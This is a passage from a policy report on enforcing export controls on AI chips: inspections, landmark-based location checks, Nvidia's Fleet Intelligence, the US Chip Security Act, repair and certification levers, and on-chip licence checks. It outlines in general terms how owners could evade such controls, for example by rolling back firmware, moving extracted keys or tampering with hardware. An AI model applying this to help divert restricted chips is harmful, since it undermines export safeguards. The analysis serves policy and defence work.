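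Inspectors also have to choose which chips to check, and the owner must not have time to prepare. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that the US bill allows "periodic" inspections without requiring them to be random or at short notice, so owners could move incriminating equipment before the visit. At an isolated site, owners could also reinstall the approved firmware before inspectors arrive. Inspectors should read the counters as well as the loaded versions, since an owner can't quickly reset the counters.

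Asking a chip to sign a report with its private key provides much better evidence than reading its label. The replica servers in the alleged Super Micro smuggling scheme carried convincing serial numbers, but a replica has no private key and cannot sign a report. A video inspection is less reliable than a visit. Avellar and Grunewald warn that an owner could stage a remote inspection or use AI to generate the footage. They suggest starting with cheap location checks and sending inspectors when something looks wrong.

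Inspectors sample only declared chips. If the owner has 10,000 declared chips and 1,000 more in a hidden building, inspectors could test all 10,000, find every one up to date, and still miss the other 1,000. The regulator has to look for hidden chips by other means, such as whistleblowers, satellite images, intelligence work and comparisons of factory output with the register.

### Checking where a chip is

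Location verification helps keep the register accurate. Trusted servers called landmarks time the chip's signed replies. Signals in optical fibre travel at roughly 200,000 kilometres per second, so the chip can be at most about 100 kilometres away for each millisecond of round-trip delay.

Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* gives the example of a chip that should be in Malaysia. If someone had moved it to Shenzhen, about 2,500 kilometres from Kuala Lumpur, its replies to a landmark server in Kuala Lumpur would take at least 25 milliseconds by fibre. The owner can add delay, which makes the chip seem farther away, but can't make the signal faster. Satellite positioning would be less reliable because, according to AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, attackers can fake its signals, which often don't reach the inside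 of a data centre.

A capable attacker could defeat the method by extracting the chip's private key and putting it in another device close to the landmark. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that supports location checks, concedes that software and firmware versions of these checks are easier to fool than tamper-proof hardware would be. It argues that they still strongly deter large smuggling operations, which would have to fake the location of many thousands of chips.

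Cost is not a serious obstacle. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a US think tank, estimated that a software system would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years. Avellar and Grunewald's later estimate is higher, but still small compared with the price of the chips. In September 2026, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research group at Georgetown University, concluded that location signals were the cheapest of the main options, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026), which describes an MIT Technology Review article.

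A chip's reply to a location check doesn't necessarily show which firmware it is running. A chip in an approved building in Malaysia could be running a version without the restriction. Since the chip has to sign a reply anyway, a regulator could ask it to include the firmware measurement and the counter with little extra work.

### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

Nvidia's tracking tool, Fleet Intelligence, is the closest thing to such a system in commercial use. It became generally available in May 2026. The customer installs a small open-source program on each server. According to Converge Digest, the program collects readings such as utilisation, power draw, temperature and memory errors, and sends them to a cloud service. It also uses Nvidia's attestation software. Most of these functions help operators find idle or failing chips.

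The agent only reads data and doesn't control the chip. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) reports that the agent works on Hopper, Blackwell and the newer Vera Rubin chips, but includes cryptographic attestation only for Blackwell and Vera Rubin. The agent therefore offers weaker evidence of which firmware an H100, a Hopper chip, is running, even though the H100 itself can produce an attestation.

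In early November 2026, Nvidia made enrolment in the tool a condition of official partner status for cloud companies in Southeast Asia, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*. On 30 November it announced a wider requirement for neoclouds (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States. These companies will use the tool in US export-control audits, and Nvidia will continue to check sites after delivery, according to Business Standard's *Nvidia tightens AI chip export controls a day before Huang's testimony*.

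It isn't clear how strict the new requirement will be. TecnoAndroid notes that Nvidia hasn't announced a start date or a method for confirming location, and TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* found no disclosed procedure or penalty for companies that don't comply. It's also unclear how much Nvidia will see. The readings go to a service that Nvidia runs, but Tom's Hardware reports that the company doesn't automatically receive location data from every customer. An auditor should find out who can read the reports and whether the customer can choose which servers to enrol.

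The tool covers 100,000 chips, about 2.5 percent of the roughly 4 million data-centre chips that Nvidia shipped in 2023 alone. Isolated sites can't use the cloud service. The requirement may still be useful, because if most honest cloud companies enrol, the regulator has fewer chips that don't report to account for.

### The Chip Security Act

The US government may soon have its own power to demand location checks. The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, passed the House Foreign Affairs Committee by 42 votes to 0 in March 2026 (The Lobby News, *Chip Security Act*). In June, Representative Huizenga proposed adding a revised text to the annual defence bill (*Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, 2026). By November, the Senate's version of the bill also contained the Act (The Korea Times, *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill*, 2026).

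On 3 December 2026, the last committee chairman whose approval the sponsors needed agreed to include the Act in the final defence bill. Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* that negotiators had made minimal changes and expected to release the package within days. As of 5 December, the Act was not yet law. Congress still had to pass the defence bill, which it has done every year for half a century.

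Huizenga's text would give the Commerce Department a year to require a "chip security mechanism" on exported AI chips. It lists several kinds:

- Periodic inspections or inventories at the customer's site.
- Periodic statements by a US company, or another company the department considers reliable, that all the chips are accounted for. The text calls these attestations, but they are promises by a company and not signed reports from a chip.
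- Location checks using landmark servers.
- Other methods that show with significant confidence that nobody has diverted the chip.

The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which supports the Act, presents on-site audits as the option for data centres with no outside connection. A company's statement would also work there, though its reliability depends on the company's honesty and competence.

#### What the text says about tampering

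Under Huizenga's version, the Commerce Department's final rule may require companies to report when a mechanism still cannot confirm that a chip is where it should be after a reasonable time for repairs. Reportable cases include evidence of attempts to "disable, spoof, falsify, manipulate, mislead, or circumvent" the mechanism. The committee's March version, which Rehman quotes, made this reporting compulsory. The change is unfortunate because the government would rely on these reports to learn that a chip had stopped responding.

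Someone who reinstalled old firmware to remove a location check would probably be trying to "disable" or "circumvent" it. It is less clear whether those words cover an owner who never installed the check. The rule could settle this by counting any chip that runs firmware older than a named version as unconfirmed, whatever the owner's reasons.

The text also allows the department to keep a record of each exported chip's location and current user, but doesn't require it. Rehman argues that the record should be compulsory. Sampling is one reason to require it, since inspectors need a list of chips to draw a random sample. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that carrying out the committee's version would cost the government only about $12 million through 2031.

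Two years after the Act takes effect, the department would report on ways to prevent tampering and estimate what it would cost an attacker to defeat them at scale. The department could then take up to two more years to require stronger measures. A chip bought in 2027 might therefore be four years old, or retired, before those requirements were imposed.

#### The industry's objections

The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But Representative Bill Foster, a Democratic co-sponsor, says Nvidia's representatives told him "yeah, of course we can do this," though they put nothing in writing, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. Foster's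 account is easy to believe because Nvidia has itself worked on location software.

Security is a stronger objection to the mechanism than feasibility. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law argues that a flaw in it could reveal the location of chips in sensitive government and military systems, because vendors sell the same chips domestically. It also fears that attackers could use the mechanism to disrupt or disable chips. The risk depends on the design, since an attacker could do much less with a mechanism that only signs replies than with one that can accept a command to stop the chip.

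Companies also worry about sales. Hindustan Times' *Jensen Huang Affair Revives Push for Chip Restrictions on Capitol Hill* reports industry executives saying that mandatory tracking would discourage export deals, and trade groups expect Chinese competitors to benefit. Huizenga's text addresses this concern by letting the Commerce Department waive the requirements if they unduly burden US competitiveness. Supporters of strict enforcement may see the waiver as a loophole, although the department would have to send Congress a detailed justification 30 days in advance.

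### Locating a chip and disabling it

Finding a chip in the wrong country doesn't stop it from working. The Act would help the government learn that someone had diverted a chip, but the government would then have to rely on investigators, prosecutors and diplomats, and an openly adversarial owner might not care about being found out.

This limit is deliberate. Nvidia has campaigned against "kill switches", and Exame's *Nvidia exige rastreamento de chips para novos parceiros no Sudeste Asiático* (2026) reports that the company says its chips have no remote off-switch. Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* says the Act forbids such a mechanism, but the Act's wording is a little weaker. The Act states that nothing in it directs the Commerce Department to require a mechanism that hinders a chip's function, such as a kill switch, and it leaves the department's other legal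 powers alone. The Act also doesn't direct the department to require physical changes to hardware for location checks, so it won't by itself lead to chips with a counter for time spent on unapproved firmware.

Infobae reports that Foster plans to introduce a bill in 2027 that would require licences to operate advanced chips, with each chip checking its licence before it connects. This would move US policy from locating chips to controlling whether they run. Owners could avoid the check by keeping their chips off outside networks if it happens only when a chip joins one. Isolation would not help them if the chip had to find a valid offline licence before computing, as in Petrie's design.

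Even then, the regulator would need attestation to find the chips whose firmware predates the licence check.

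## Using support, repair and certification to make owners update

Attestation can show that an owner has kept old firmware, but it can't make the owner replace it. A vendor can encourage owners to update by reserving certain commercial benefits for chips that run the current signed version. Petrie suggests two such conditions for chips that customers already have, in case a government can't order the update. Owners might have to install the restricted firmware to keep their warranty or a "presumption of approval", under which the US Commerce Department expects to approve their future purchases.

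Unlike a technical block, the loss of a warranty leaves a chip able to run its old firmware and compute as fast as before. The owner feels the loss later, when a chip breaks, new software needs a newer driver, or the owner wants more chips. Whether this makes the owner update depends on how easily they can get repairs, drivers and chips elsewhere.

### What a vendor or regulator can withhold

| Benefit | When the owner misses it | What the owner could use instead |
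|---|---|---|
| Warranty replacement | When a chip fails in its first few years | Spare chips or independent repair |
| Repair after the warranty ends | When an older chip fails | Spare chips or independent repair |
| Compatible drivers | When new software needs a newer driver | The old driver and older software |
| Certified-system or partner status | When a customer or supplier asks for it | Customers and suppliers who don't ask |
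| Approval for further purchases | At the next order | Smuggled, rented or rival chips |

Before providing support, repairs or certification, the vendor should ask for attestation that includes the minimum-version counter, and compare the customer's list of chips with its own sales records.

Drivers come closest to technically forcing owners to update, because a new Nvidia driver usually comes with new control firmware. An isolated site with a stable workload can do without the new driver and firmware, but a team developing new AI models would probably find that harder because its software changes more often.

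The warranty gives owners a reason to update only until it expires. Nvidia's warranty normally lasts three years, according to *In China, repair demand for banned Nvidia AI chipsets booms* (2025), a Reuters report published by BNN Bloomberg. Coverage for most of the data-centre chips Nvidia shipped in 2023 therefore ends during 2026. By 2027, a regulator could do little through the warranty to spread a new restriction to those chips.

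### The PlayStation 3 and the US Air Force

Sony tried something similar with the PlayStation 3. Older models had a feature called Install Other OS, which let owners install a second operating system such as Linux. Sony left it out of the slimmer model launched in September 2009. In March 2010, citing security concerns, the company announced that system software update 3.21, due on 1 April, would also remove it from the older consoles.

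Sony didn't force owners to install the update. PlayStation Blog's *PS3 Firmware (v3.21) Update* (2010) told consumers and organisations that they could decline it, and listed what they would lose:

- Access to the PlayStation Network, including online games and chat.
- Games and Blu-ray videos that required version 3.21 or later.
- Copyright-protected videos stored on a media server.
- Any new features and improvements in later versions.

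Owners who accepted the update lost access to anything they had stored on the hard drive's Linux partition. Households that had bought the console for games still had good reason to accept it.

The US Air Force Research Laboratory had bought its consoles for their processors, which were cheap for their speed. According to Tom's Hardware's *Air Force Unhappy With Removal of Linux from PS3*, the Air Force had already linked 336 consoles into a cluster and planned to add 2,200 more. It didn't rely on Sony for updates, so its existing machines went on running Linux on the old firmware. A computing cluster had no use for online games or films, and nothing on Sony's list gave the laboratory a reason to update.

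The work continued on a larger scale. Littell (2010) announced in *AFRL to hold ribbon cutting for Condor supercomputer* that the laboratory would open a cluster of 1,760 PlayStation 3 processors and 168 graphics processors on 1 December, eight months after the update. The system cost about $2 million. Mark Barnell, who directed the laboratory's high-power computing, estimated that equivalent equipment would have cost 10 to 20 times as much.

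The laboratory's difficulty was with repairs. Kotaku's *U.S. Air Force Does Not Sound Pleased With The PS3's Recent Change* reported its spokesperson's complaint that refurbished consoles came back from Sony with the new firmware and would no longer accept Linux, "which seems wrong". Buying new consoles from Sony wouldn't have helped, because the slim model had never supported Linux. The laboratory expected to keep using its existing consoles and to have trouble replacing any that broke.

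An AI chip vendor could use repairs in the same way. During a repair the vendor has physical access to the chip, perhaps for the only time after the sale, and can make changes that the owner would refuse to make. Before returning an H100, the vendor would have to raise the minimum-version counter and make sure the counter covers the control firmware, since the owner's host still holds the old package. Owners who expect this may decide not to send chips back, so it would mostly work on owners who hadn't thought about it or who badly needed the repair.

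The Air Force case is a poor guide to how owners would respond to a legal restriction. Sony was making a commercial decision about its own product, and the Air Force broke no rule by declining the update, so it could discuss its old firmware with reporters. An owner evading an export restriction would have to hide the evasion and would risk penalties as well as inconvenience. But that owner might also have more to protect. At $30,000 each, 10,000 AI chips would cost $300 million, 150 times as much as the whole Air Force cluster, and would justify far more spending on spare parts and private repairs.

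### How quickly an unsupported fleet shrinks

Without replacements, an owner's fleet gets smaller as chips fail. If an owner starts with *N* chips and permanently loses a fraction *r* of those remaining each year, the number left after *t* years is *N*(1 − *r*)^*t*. For 10,000 chips and an assumed loss of 5 percent a year, that gives

10,000 × 0.95^3 ≈ 8,570

after three years. At that rate it would take about 13 and a half years to lose half the fleet.

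Most published failure rates measure interruptions rather than dead chips. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026), a paper on network faults, cites one failure every 56.6 hours in a cluster of 3,000 chips. That is about 155 failures a year, or 5.2 percent per chip, which happens to match the assumed rate. But the same paper describes a training run by Meta on 992 of Nvidia's older A100 chips that had to restart about once every 14 hours, which works out to 63 percent per chip per year. A restart can leave every chip in working order, so neither rate measures how many chips an owner would have to throw away.

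*Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (2025) examined two and a half years of errors on a large academic system with A40, A100 and H100 chips, and projected that larger systems would need 5 to 20 percent spare capacity to cope with failures. The GPU System Processor, which runs the H100's main control firmware, was the component most prone to errors. If a vendor can reduce those errors with new firmware, owners have an ordinary reason to install it, and the vendor could include the restriction in the same release.

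The people who repair the chips offer a more useful rate. Industry sources told Reuters that an Nvidia chip generally lasts two to five years before it needs repair, depending on use and maintenance. Suppose chips need repair on average once every *L* years, failures are equally likely at any time, and workshops fix a share *s* of them. The number left after three years is then 10,000 × *e*^(−3(1 − *s*)/*L*), where *e* is about 2.718. The success rates in the table are invented.

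| Average time before repair | No repairs | 75% of repairs succeed | 90% of repairs succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 5,490 | 8,610 | 9,420 |
| 2 years | 2,230 | 6,870 | 8,610 |

Without any repairs, the losses are much worse than the 5 percent example suggests. A competent workshop may bring the owner back to about 8,600 working chips. The two-to-five-year estimate comes from unnamed people who see many broken chips, including some that have run around the clock for years, so it may be too pessimistic for a well-kept site. Failures may also come late, as parts wear out, which would leave more chips working after three years than the table shows.

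Falling behind competitors may hurt the owner more than losing chips. An owner who refuses an update and keeps 8,600 working H100s still has most of the computing power it paid for, but its competitors will be buying faster Blackwell and Rubin chips.

### Repair without the vendor

China already has a repair trade that works without Nvidia's support. The United States banned sales of the H100 and A100 to China in 2022, and Nvidia can't legally repair or replace restricted chips there. By July 2025, around a dozen small companies were offering to fix smuggled chips, according to two of the companies. One had repaired gaming cards for 15 years and began working on AI chips in late 2024. It said it was repairing up to 500 a month and had a room for 256 servers, where it could test chips under conditions like those in a customer's data centre. The other could repair up to 200 a month.

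The two repair companies test software, repair fans and circuit boards, diagnose memory faults and replace broken parts. The larger company charged 10,000 to 20,000 yuan ($1,400 to $2,800) per chip, and the other charged about 10 percent of the original price. An Nvidia spokesperson told Reuters that using restricted products without approved hardware, software and support was "a nonstarter, both technically and economically." Nvidia has an interest in saying this, and the repairers have an interest in exaggerating their success. Reuters didn't report how many repaired chips kept working.

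Even so, repair at these prices is hard to call "a nonstarter". If each chip needs repair every two to five years, a fleet of 10,000 would need 2,000 to 5,000 repairs a year, or about 170 to 420 a month. The larger company could handle all of them, and at its prices the owner would pay $2.8 million to $14 million a year to maintain chips that cost $300 million.

The existence of this trade also makes a warranty less valuable. Take a $30,000 chip with a one in five chance of failing each year. If nobody can repair it, losing warranty cover costs the owner an average of $6,000 a year. If a workshop charges $2,800 per attempt and succeeds three times in four, the average cost falls to

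0.2 × ($2,800 + 0.25 × $30,000) = $2,060.

An owner who gains more than that from running without the restriction can afford to give up the warranty.

Known repair capacity was still small in 2025. The two companies together could repair 8,400 chips a year, enough to maintain perhaps 17,000 to 42,000. A country with a million unsupported chips would need 200,000 to 500,000 repairs a year. The trade could grow to meet some of that demand, and other Chinese workshops have shown they have the skill and equipment to do delicate work in large quantities. Tom's Hardware's *Leaked video exposes how industrial-scale Chinese factories are dismantling RTX 5090s* describes technicians removing the processor and memory chips from gaming cards and moving them to boards that suit servers. The outlet guesses that China's workshops convert thousands of cards a day. An H100 is harder to work on, though, because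 its memory is in the same package as the processor.

Independent repairers can't sign new firmware, but an owner who stays on the old version only needs them to keep the hardware working. Cutting more owners off from official repairs would also bring these repairers more customers, so the threat of a cutoff will probably work less well each time a regulator uses it.

### Certification as a legal gate: Wi-Fi routers

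A regulator can also refuse to certify a product for sale unless its firmware meets certain conditions. The US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) does this with Wi-Fi equipment. Some routers had interfered with airport weather radars, at least sometimes because people had illegally modified them, according to CommLawBlog's *Marketing Wi-Fi Gear with Changeable Country Code Draws $200,000 Penalty and More* (2016), by a group of telecommunications lawyers.

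In March 2014 the FCC adopted a rule requiring makers of equipment for the 5 GHz radio bands, which it calls U-NII, to secure the equipment's software. Under the current text in the eCFR, the government's online code of regulations, third parties must not be able to reprogram a device to transmit outside the limits for which the FCC certified it. Makers can choose how to prevent this, such as with electronic signatures, but must describe the method when they apply for authorisation. The FCC's guidance to applicants, *Software Security Requirements for U-NII Devices* (2014), states that the Commission declined to prescribe particular security protocols.

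This freedom led some makers to block too much. A later version of the guidance included a question about how a device prevented the installation of outside firmware "such as DD-WRT", a popular open-source replacement for a router's own software. Many people took this to mean that makers had to block all such software. Julius Knapp, the head of the FCC's engineering office, corrected this impression in a blog post, which Ronan (2015) forwarded to a mailing list in *FCC update re*. Knapp wrote that the FCC was concerned only with changes that would take a radio out of compliance, and that it had revised the guidance to make this clear.

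#### The TP-Link settlement

By then the router maker TP-Link had started to lock out all outside firmware. Separately, it was in trouble because several of its models had a setting that let users raise the transmission power above the approved level on certain channels. The FCC's Enforcement Bureau reached a $200,000 settlement with the company in 2016, according to the FCC's record. Benton Institute's *FCC Reaches $200,000 Settlement With TP-Link In Wi-Fi Router Investigation* adds that TP-Link stopped selling the non-compliant units and agreed to a compliance programme.

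The FCC fined TP-Link over power levels. Separately, the company had blocked outside firmware to comply with the security rule for 5 GHz devices. Accounts of the case sometimes mix up these two issues. CommLawBlog describes the violation as a problem with 5 GHz routers, while the digital-rights group EFF places it in the 2.4 GHz band. In the settlement, TP-Link agreed to seek a less drastic way to comply with the security rule by working with open-source developers and Wi-Fi chip makers, so that customers could install other firmware without changing the radio's limits. CommLawBlog's lawyers found this unusual because no FCC rule required a router to accept outside firmware.

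For a regulator of AI chips, the routers that people already had are the more important part of the case. TP-Link (2016) said it had put compliant firmware on its website in late 2015 and encouraged customers to download it. It also told customers that the new security rule didn't apply to routers produced before June 2016. The FCC had changed what TP-Link could sell and had fined it for selling noncompliant routers, but a household that ignored the download could keep using a router with the old setting.

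A similar rule could still be useful for AI chips. Before approving a chip model for export, the regulator could require the vendor to state which firmware versions the chip accepts, how the factory sets the minimum-version counter and who can raise it. Chipmakers' public documents often leave out these details. The regulator could then fine the vendor if the answers were wrong. Certification would make rollback protection more reliable on new chips but do little about an H100 that an owner already has.

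#### When certification gets in the way of updates

Certification can also keep owners on old firmware by accident. In October 2025 the FCC adopted rules that barred changes to authorised equipment if the changed version would fall under its national-security restrictions. It extended those restrictions to foreign-made drones in December and foreign-made routers in March 2026. The FCC's *Protecting Against National Security Threats to the Communications Supply Chain* (2026) explains that even a security update to a router somebody already owned would have counted as a forbidden change.

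The FCC had to waive its own rule to let those updates continue. In May 2026 it extended the waivers until at least 1 January 2029 (FCC, *Office of Engineering and Technology Announces Extension and Expansion of Waiver*, 2026). A regulator that certifies AI chips should therefore decide in advance which firmware changes need a new approval. If every change does, urgent repairs will be delayed, and an owner who wants to stay on an old version will have a plausible excuse.

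The October 2025 rules also let the FCC stop further imports and sales of equipment it has already authorised, while allowing people to keep using what they have. Making support, repair and certification depend on updates has roughly the same effect on an owner of AI chips. It limits the number of unrestricted devices without switching any off.

Certain 6 GHz Wi-Fi devices must contact an approved database at least once a day to learn which frequencies they may use. A device that fails to make contact one day can keep transmitting until 11:59 p.m. the next day, then must stop until it reconnects. Before authorising a device, the database operator must also check that its FCC certification is valid. Certification leads to a technical block here because the rule requires the device itself to stop. An isolated AI chip couldn't use a daily network check, but a regulator could apply the same principle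 by certifying only chips that require an offline licence.

### Which owners would respond

Cloud companies that buy new chips every year are the easiest to influence. Suppose a company has 10,000 chips and wants another 5,000 at $30,000 each. If the vendor will fill the order only after the company updates its existing chips, refusing puts a $150 million purchase at risk. The company's customers may also ask about its suppliers, and it may have a partnership with the vendor that it wants to keep. Nvidia already makes its tracking tool, Fleet Intelligence, a condition of partner status for some cloud companies. Most of these regular buyers would probably update unless the restriction threatened their business, though some might delay.

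Companies that can buy some chips legally are harder to predict. Earlier in 2026, China approved imports of Nvidia's H200, a Hopper chip more powerful than the versions Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market, according to PC Gamer's *China reportedly approves imports of Nvidia's H200 GPU*. The US government was considering a limit of 75,000 chips per Chinese customer. A company hoping for a share of those chips has something to lose by refusing an update.

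Demand for permitted chips is strong. Chinese companies have ordered more than 10 million of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500 desktop chips, while Nvidia plans to make 6 million over the next one to two years, according to reporting relayed in Korea JoongAng Daily's *Chinese AI firms build makeshift clusters from Nvidia desktop chips*. With orders so far above supply, the vendor can insist on conditions. But Beijing may still refuse to let companies buy the chips in bulk, and domestic alternatives are improving. Alibaba is training its next model on its own chips, though Chinese AI chips remain scarce.

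The pressure on owners to update also weakens as export controls tighten, because a customer who can no longer buy or rent the best chips has one less reason to keep the vendor satisfied. For example, on 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department announced a licence requirement for advanced chips going to data centres anywhere in the world that provide large-scale computing to Chinese companies.

A vendor has nothing left to withhold from a buyer of smuggled H100s. The chips have no warranty, Nvidia can't legally repair them, and the buyer never expected approval for another order. Chinese tenders reviewed by Reuters show that some buyers of banned chips were government and military bodies, which probably have the money to pay for repairs and good reasons to keep foreign technicians away from their machines. A government that built up a large stock before breaking an agreement would be in a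 similar position.

The regulator could instead offer such owners legal access to new chips. Petrie points out that licensing firmware might let vendors sell chips to customers whom export controls would otherwise exclude. A buyer who has been relying on smugglers might accept restricted chips in return for a warranty and a regular supply. But the buyer could run the new chips under the restriction and keep the old ones on their original firmware in another building. To prevent this, the regulator would have to make the offer conditional on the buyer handing in or updating the old chips, but it may not know how many there are.

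## Judging resistance to physical tampering

Commercial pressure has little effect on a buyer of smuggled chips, or on a government that already has all the chips it needs. The chip's own signature check, minimum-version counter and usage meter might still stop these owners. But all three are circuits in the owner's possession, so the owner can try to tamper with them physically.

Chip security usually protects the user from other people, but O'Gara and colleagues point out that when AI chips are restricted, the user may be the attacker. An owner has years to work and can buy spare chips to practise on, ruining them without anyone noticing. Physical attacks include disturbing a chip's power supply during a check, reading secrets from its wiring or emissions, and editing its circuits.

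Some tampering tools are getting cheaper, including the electron microscopes that image a chip and the ion beams that can alter one. Chips are getting denser, which makes it harder for an attacker to find and change a particular circuit, but also harder for an inspector to find a hidden change.

O'Gara and colleagues define tamper-proof hardware relative to the attackers who matter and what they can spend. A vendor who calls a chip tamper-proof should therefore say which attackers it has in mind and what budget it assumes they have.

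### The cost of the first chip and the next ten thousand

A regulator can usually tolerate a laboratory bypassing the restrictions on one chip, because one chip can't train a leading AI model. The danger is a bypass that is cheap to apply to many chips. If finding the bypass costs *F* and applying it costs *c* per chip, unlocking *N* chips costs *F* + *Nc*.

Suppose *F* is $20 million and the owner has 10,000 chips. If applying the bypass means loading a file, at $10 per chip, the total is $20.1 million, or about $2,000 per chip. If each chip needs skilled work costing $40,000, including the chips that break, the total is $420 million, or $42,000 per chip. These figures are invented, but an H100 costs about $30,000, so in the second case the owner would do better to look for unrestricted chips on the black market. The work would also be slow, since ten workstations that each finish one chip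 a day would need 1,000 days.

| Kind of attack | First chip | Each further chip |
|---|---|---|
| Exploiting a flaw in the firmware or licence check | Months of expert study | Almost nothing |
| Disturbing a check while it runs | Special equipment and many failed attempts | The same equipment again, perhaps at every start |
| Editing the circuits | An advanced laboratory | Nearly the same work again, with some chips lost |
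| Stealing a secret that all the chips share | Depends on who holds the secret | Almost nothing |
| Hiding a weakness in the design before manufacture | An accomplice at the vendor or factory | Nothing |

Expensive work on one chip can also make the others cheap to attack. An owner might take a chip apart to study its firmware, find a flaw, and then exploit it through software on every chip of that model. Petrie and Aarne describe a similar weakness in enclosures that destroy a key when opened. If the chip needs that key only to unlock its firmware, an attacker who obtains one readable copy of the firmware, perhaps from a single disloyal employee at the manufacturer, can use it on every chip.

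Physical tampering can also get cheaper with practice. Chinese workshops, for example, now routinely move processors between graphics boards, which is delicate work. An auditor should therefore ask a test laboratory what it would cost to unlock the hundredth chip as well as the first.

Ansari applies similar reasoning to three kinds of attacker. Companies avoiding fees or reports will mostly look for flaws in logic. Well-funded groups outside government can attempt selective physical attacks. Governments can edit individual chips, but Ansari considers it economically implausible that even they would edit thousands. A government's more serious option is to plant a weakness during design or manufacture, which would affect an entire production run.

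O'Gara and colleagues suggest using different designs, so that one successful attack works on only some chips. They also note that new generations arrive about every two years. If the vendor fixes the known flaws each time, attackers have to start again, though this doesn't help against an owner who is content to keep the old generation.

### What the experts told Baker and colleagues

Baker and colleagues drew on interviews with 18 experts for their 2025 study and concluded that the relevant security features of current and next-generation AI chips are unlikely to be robust. Their evidence includes the secure boot failures at Apple, SpaceX and Nvidia. They also criticise how companies develop and test chips.

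Intel reported that its own staff found all 21 hardware vulnerabilities it counted for 2024. This could mean that Intel's staff are thorough, or that few outsiders are looking. Companies that pay outsiders to find flaws rarely offer more than $100,000, even for a critical hardware flaw. That is about the price of three H100s, and someone with 10,000 restricted chips could pay far more. CNAS recommended in 2024 that the US government set up a public prize for finding flaws in the security hardware of existing AI chips.

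One expert told Baker and colleagues that it is "very difficult" to convince hardware companies to give up performance for security. Several experts recommended a hardware security module, a part of the chip that handles only security and is therefore simpler to protect. Baker and colleagues say that leading AI chips lack one, and cite the broad duties of Nvidia's GPU System Processor. They may underrate the H100, which has separate processors for start-up checks and encryption keys in the reconstruction by Gu and colleagues.

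A flaw in the circuits or the permanent boot code can't be patched, so removing it means replacing the chips. Baker and colleagues illustrate the cost with a figure of $120 billion to replace four million H100s. If a regulator would replace that many chips over such a flaw, a test programme that lowered the chance of one by one percentage point would be worth up to $1.2 billion.

There is also evidence that persistent security work makes devices harder to break into. People often broke the iPhone's secure boot in the early and middle 2010s, but this has since become much harder. The iPhone is a useful comparison because millions of people have physical access to one and some of them want to remove its restrictions. However, attackers may have methods they haven't published. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that existing AI chips may be secure enough.

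Newer products still have problems. Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, reported further attacks on the protected areas that processors set aside for sensitive work.

### Thousands of licence checks in one chip

The offline licence that Petrie proposed in 2024 relies on a single check in firmware, so an attacker has to defeat only that check. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, his 2025 design, spreads thousands of independent checks across the chip's circuits. Each check is in a "security block", which works as follows:

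1. When the chip powers on, the block's usage allowance is zero.
2. The block generates a random number. A controller on the chip collects the numbers from all the blocks, and the owner passes them to the authority that issues licences.
3. The authority signs a licence for each number.
4. The block checks the signature against a public key built into its circuits, then increases its allowance.
5. Each operation reduces the allowance by one. At zero, the block stops a small but essential piece of the chip's logic, such as an adder or a switch that directs data.

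Errors in a few places can spoil a whole computation, so an attacker would have to get past nearly all the blocks without damaging the logic beside them. Suppose the attacker could do this to each block with 99.9 percent reliability. The chance of succeeding on all 10,000 blocks in a chip would be

0.999^10,000 ≈ 0.00005,

or about 1 in 22,000.

The blocks would take up little space. Most of a block is the circuit that checks signatures, which needs roughly 9,000 logic gates, or 36,000 transistors at four per gate. The paper rounds this up to 40,000 for the whole block. For 10,000 blocks in a chip the size of an H100, which has 80 billion transistors, the calculation is

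10,000 × 40,000 = 400 million, and 400 million ÷ 80 billion = 0.5 percent.

Ansari thinks 40,000 transistors per block is barely enough once designers add protection against electrical interference and against attackers who read secrets from power use. Power use is less of a concern in the main design, because its blocks store only a public key, which isn't secret. But some of the paper's alternative blocks do store secrets, and all of them need protection against interference. Even if these protections tripled the size of every block, the blocks would take up only 1.5 percent of the chip in total. The harder part is probably fitting thousands of blocks into a fast chip without slowing it down or making it less reliable.

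The 1 in 22,000 figure depends on the blocks failing independently. If they all share a design flaw, an attacker who finds it could defeat all 10,000 on every chip. The paper therefore suggests mixing several designs, including some that use different cryptography and some that use none.

A stolen licensing key would be just as damaging. Because the matching public key is part of the circuits, nobody could replace it on chips already made. The paper suggests requiring several parties to approve each licence and using different keys for different batches of chips.

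The design also creates work for honest owners. Each chip would send out about 10 kilobytes of random numbers for each round of licences, or 100 megabytes for a site with 10,000 chips. The owner of an isolated site may be reluctant to release that much random-looking data, since secrets could be hidden in it. The site would also need new licences after every power cut.

*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* mainly aims to stop a secret, non-government project with a budget of about $1 billion from unlocking 10,000 or more chips. Such a project could spend $100,000 on each of 10,000 chips, more than three times the price of an H100. The design therefore has to make each chip very expensive to unlock, at least while attackers have no easier way to get computing power.

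This design has not yet been built. A first test could put a few hundred blocks on a small experimental chip and measure their size, their effect on speed, and how often they wrongly stop working. Outside laboratories should then receive the full design and enough samples to practise on. The most useful things for them to measure would be the cost of unlocking each additional chip, the share of chips they ruin, and whether one discovery defeats many blocks. Engineers would also have to examine the layout of a real AI chip to confirm that no useful work can bypass the blocks.

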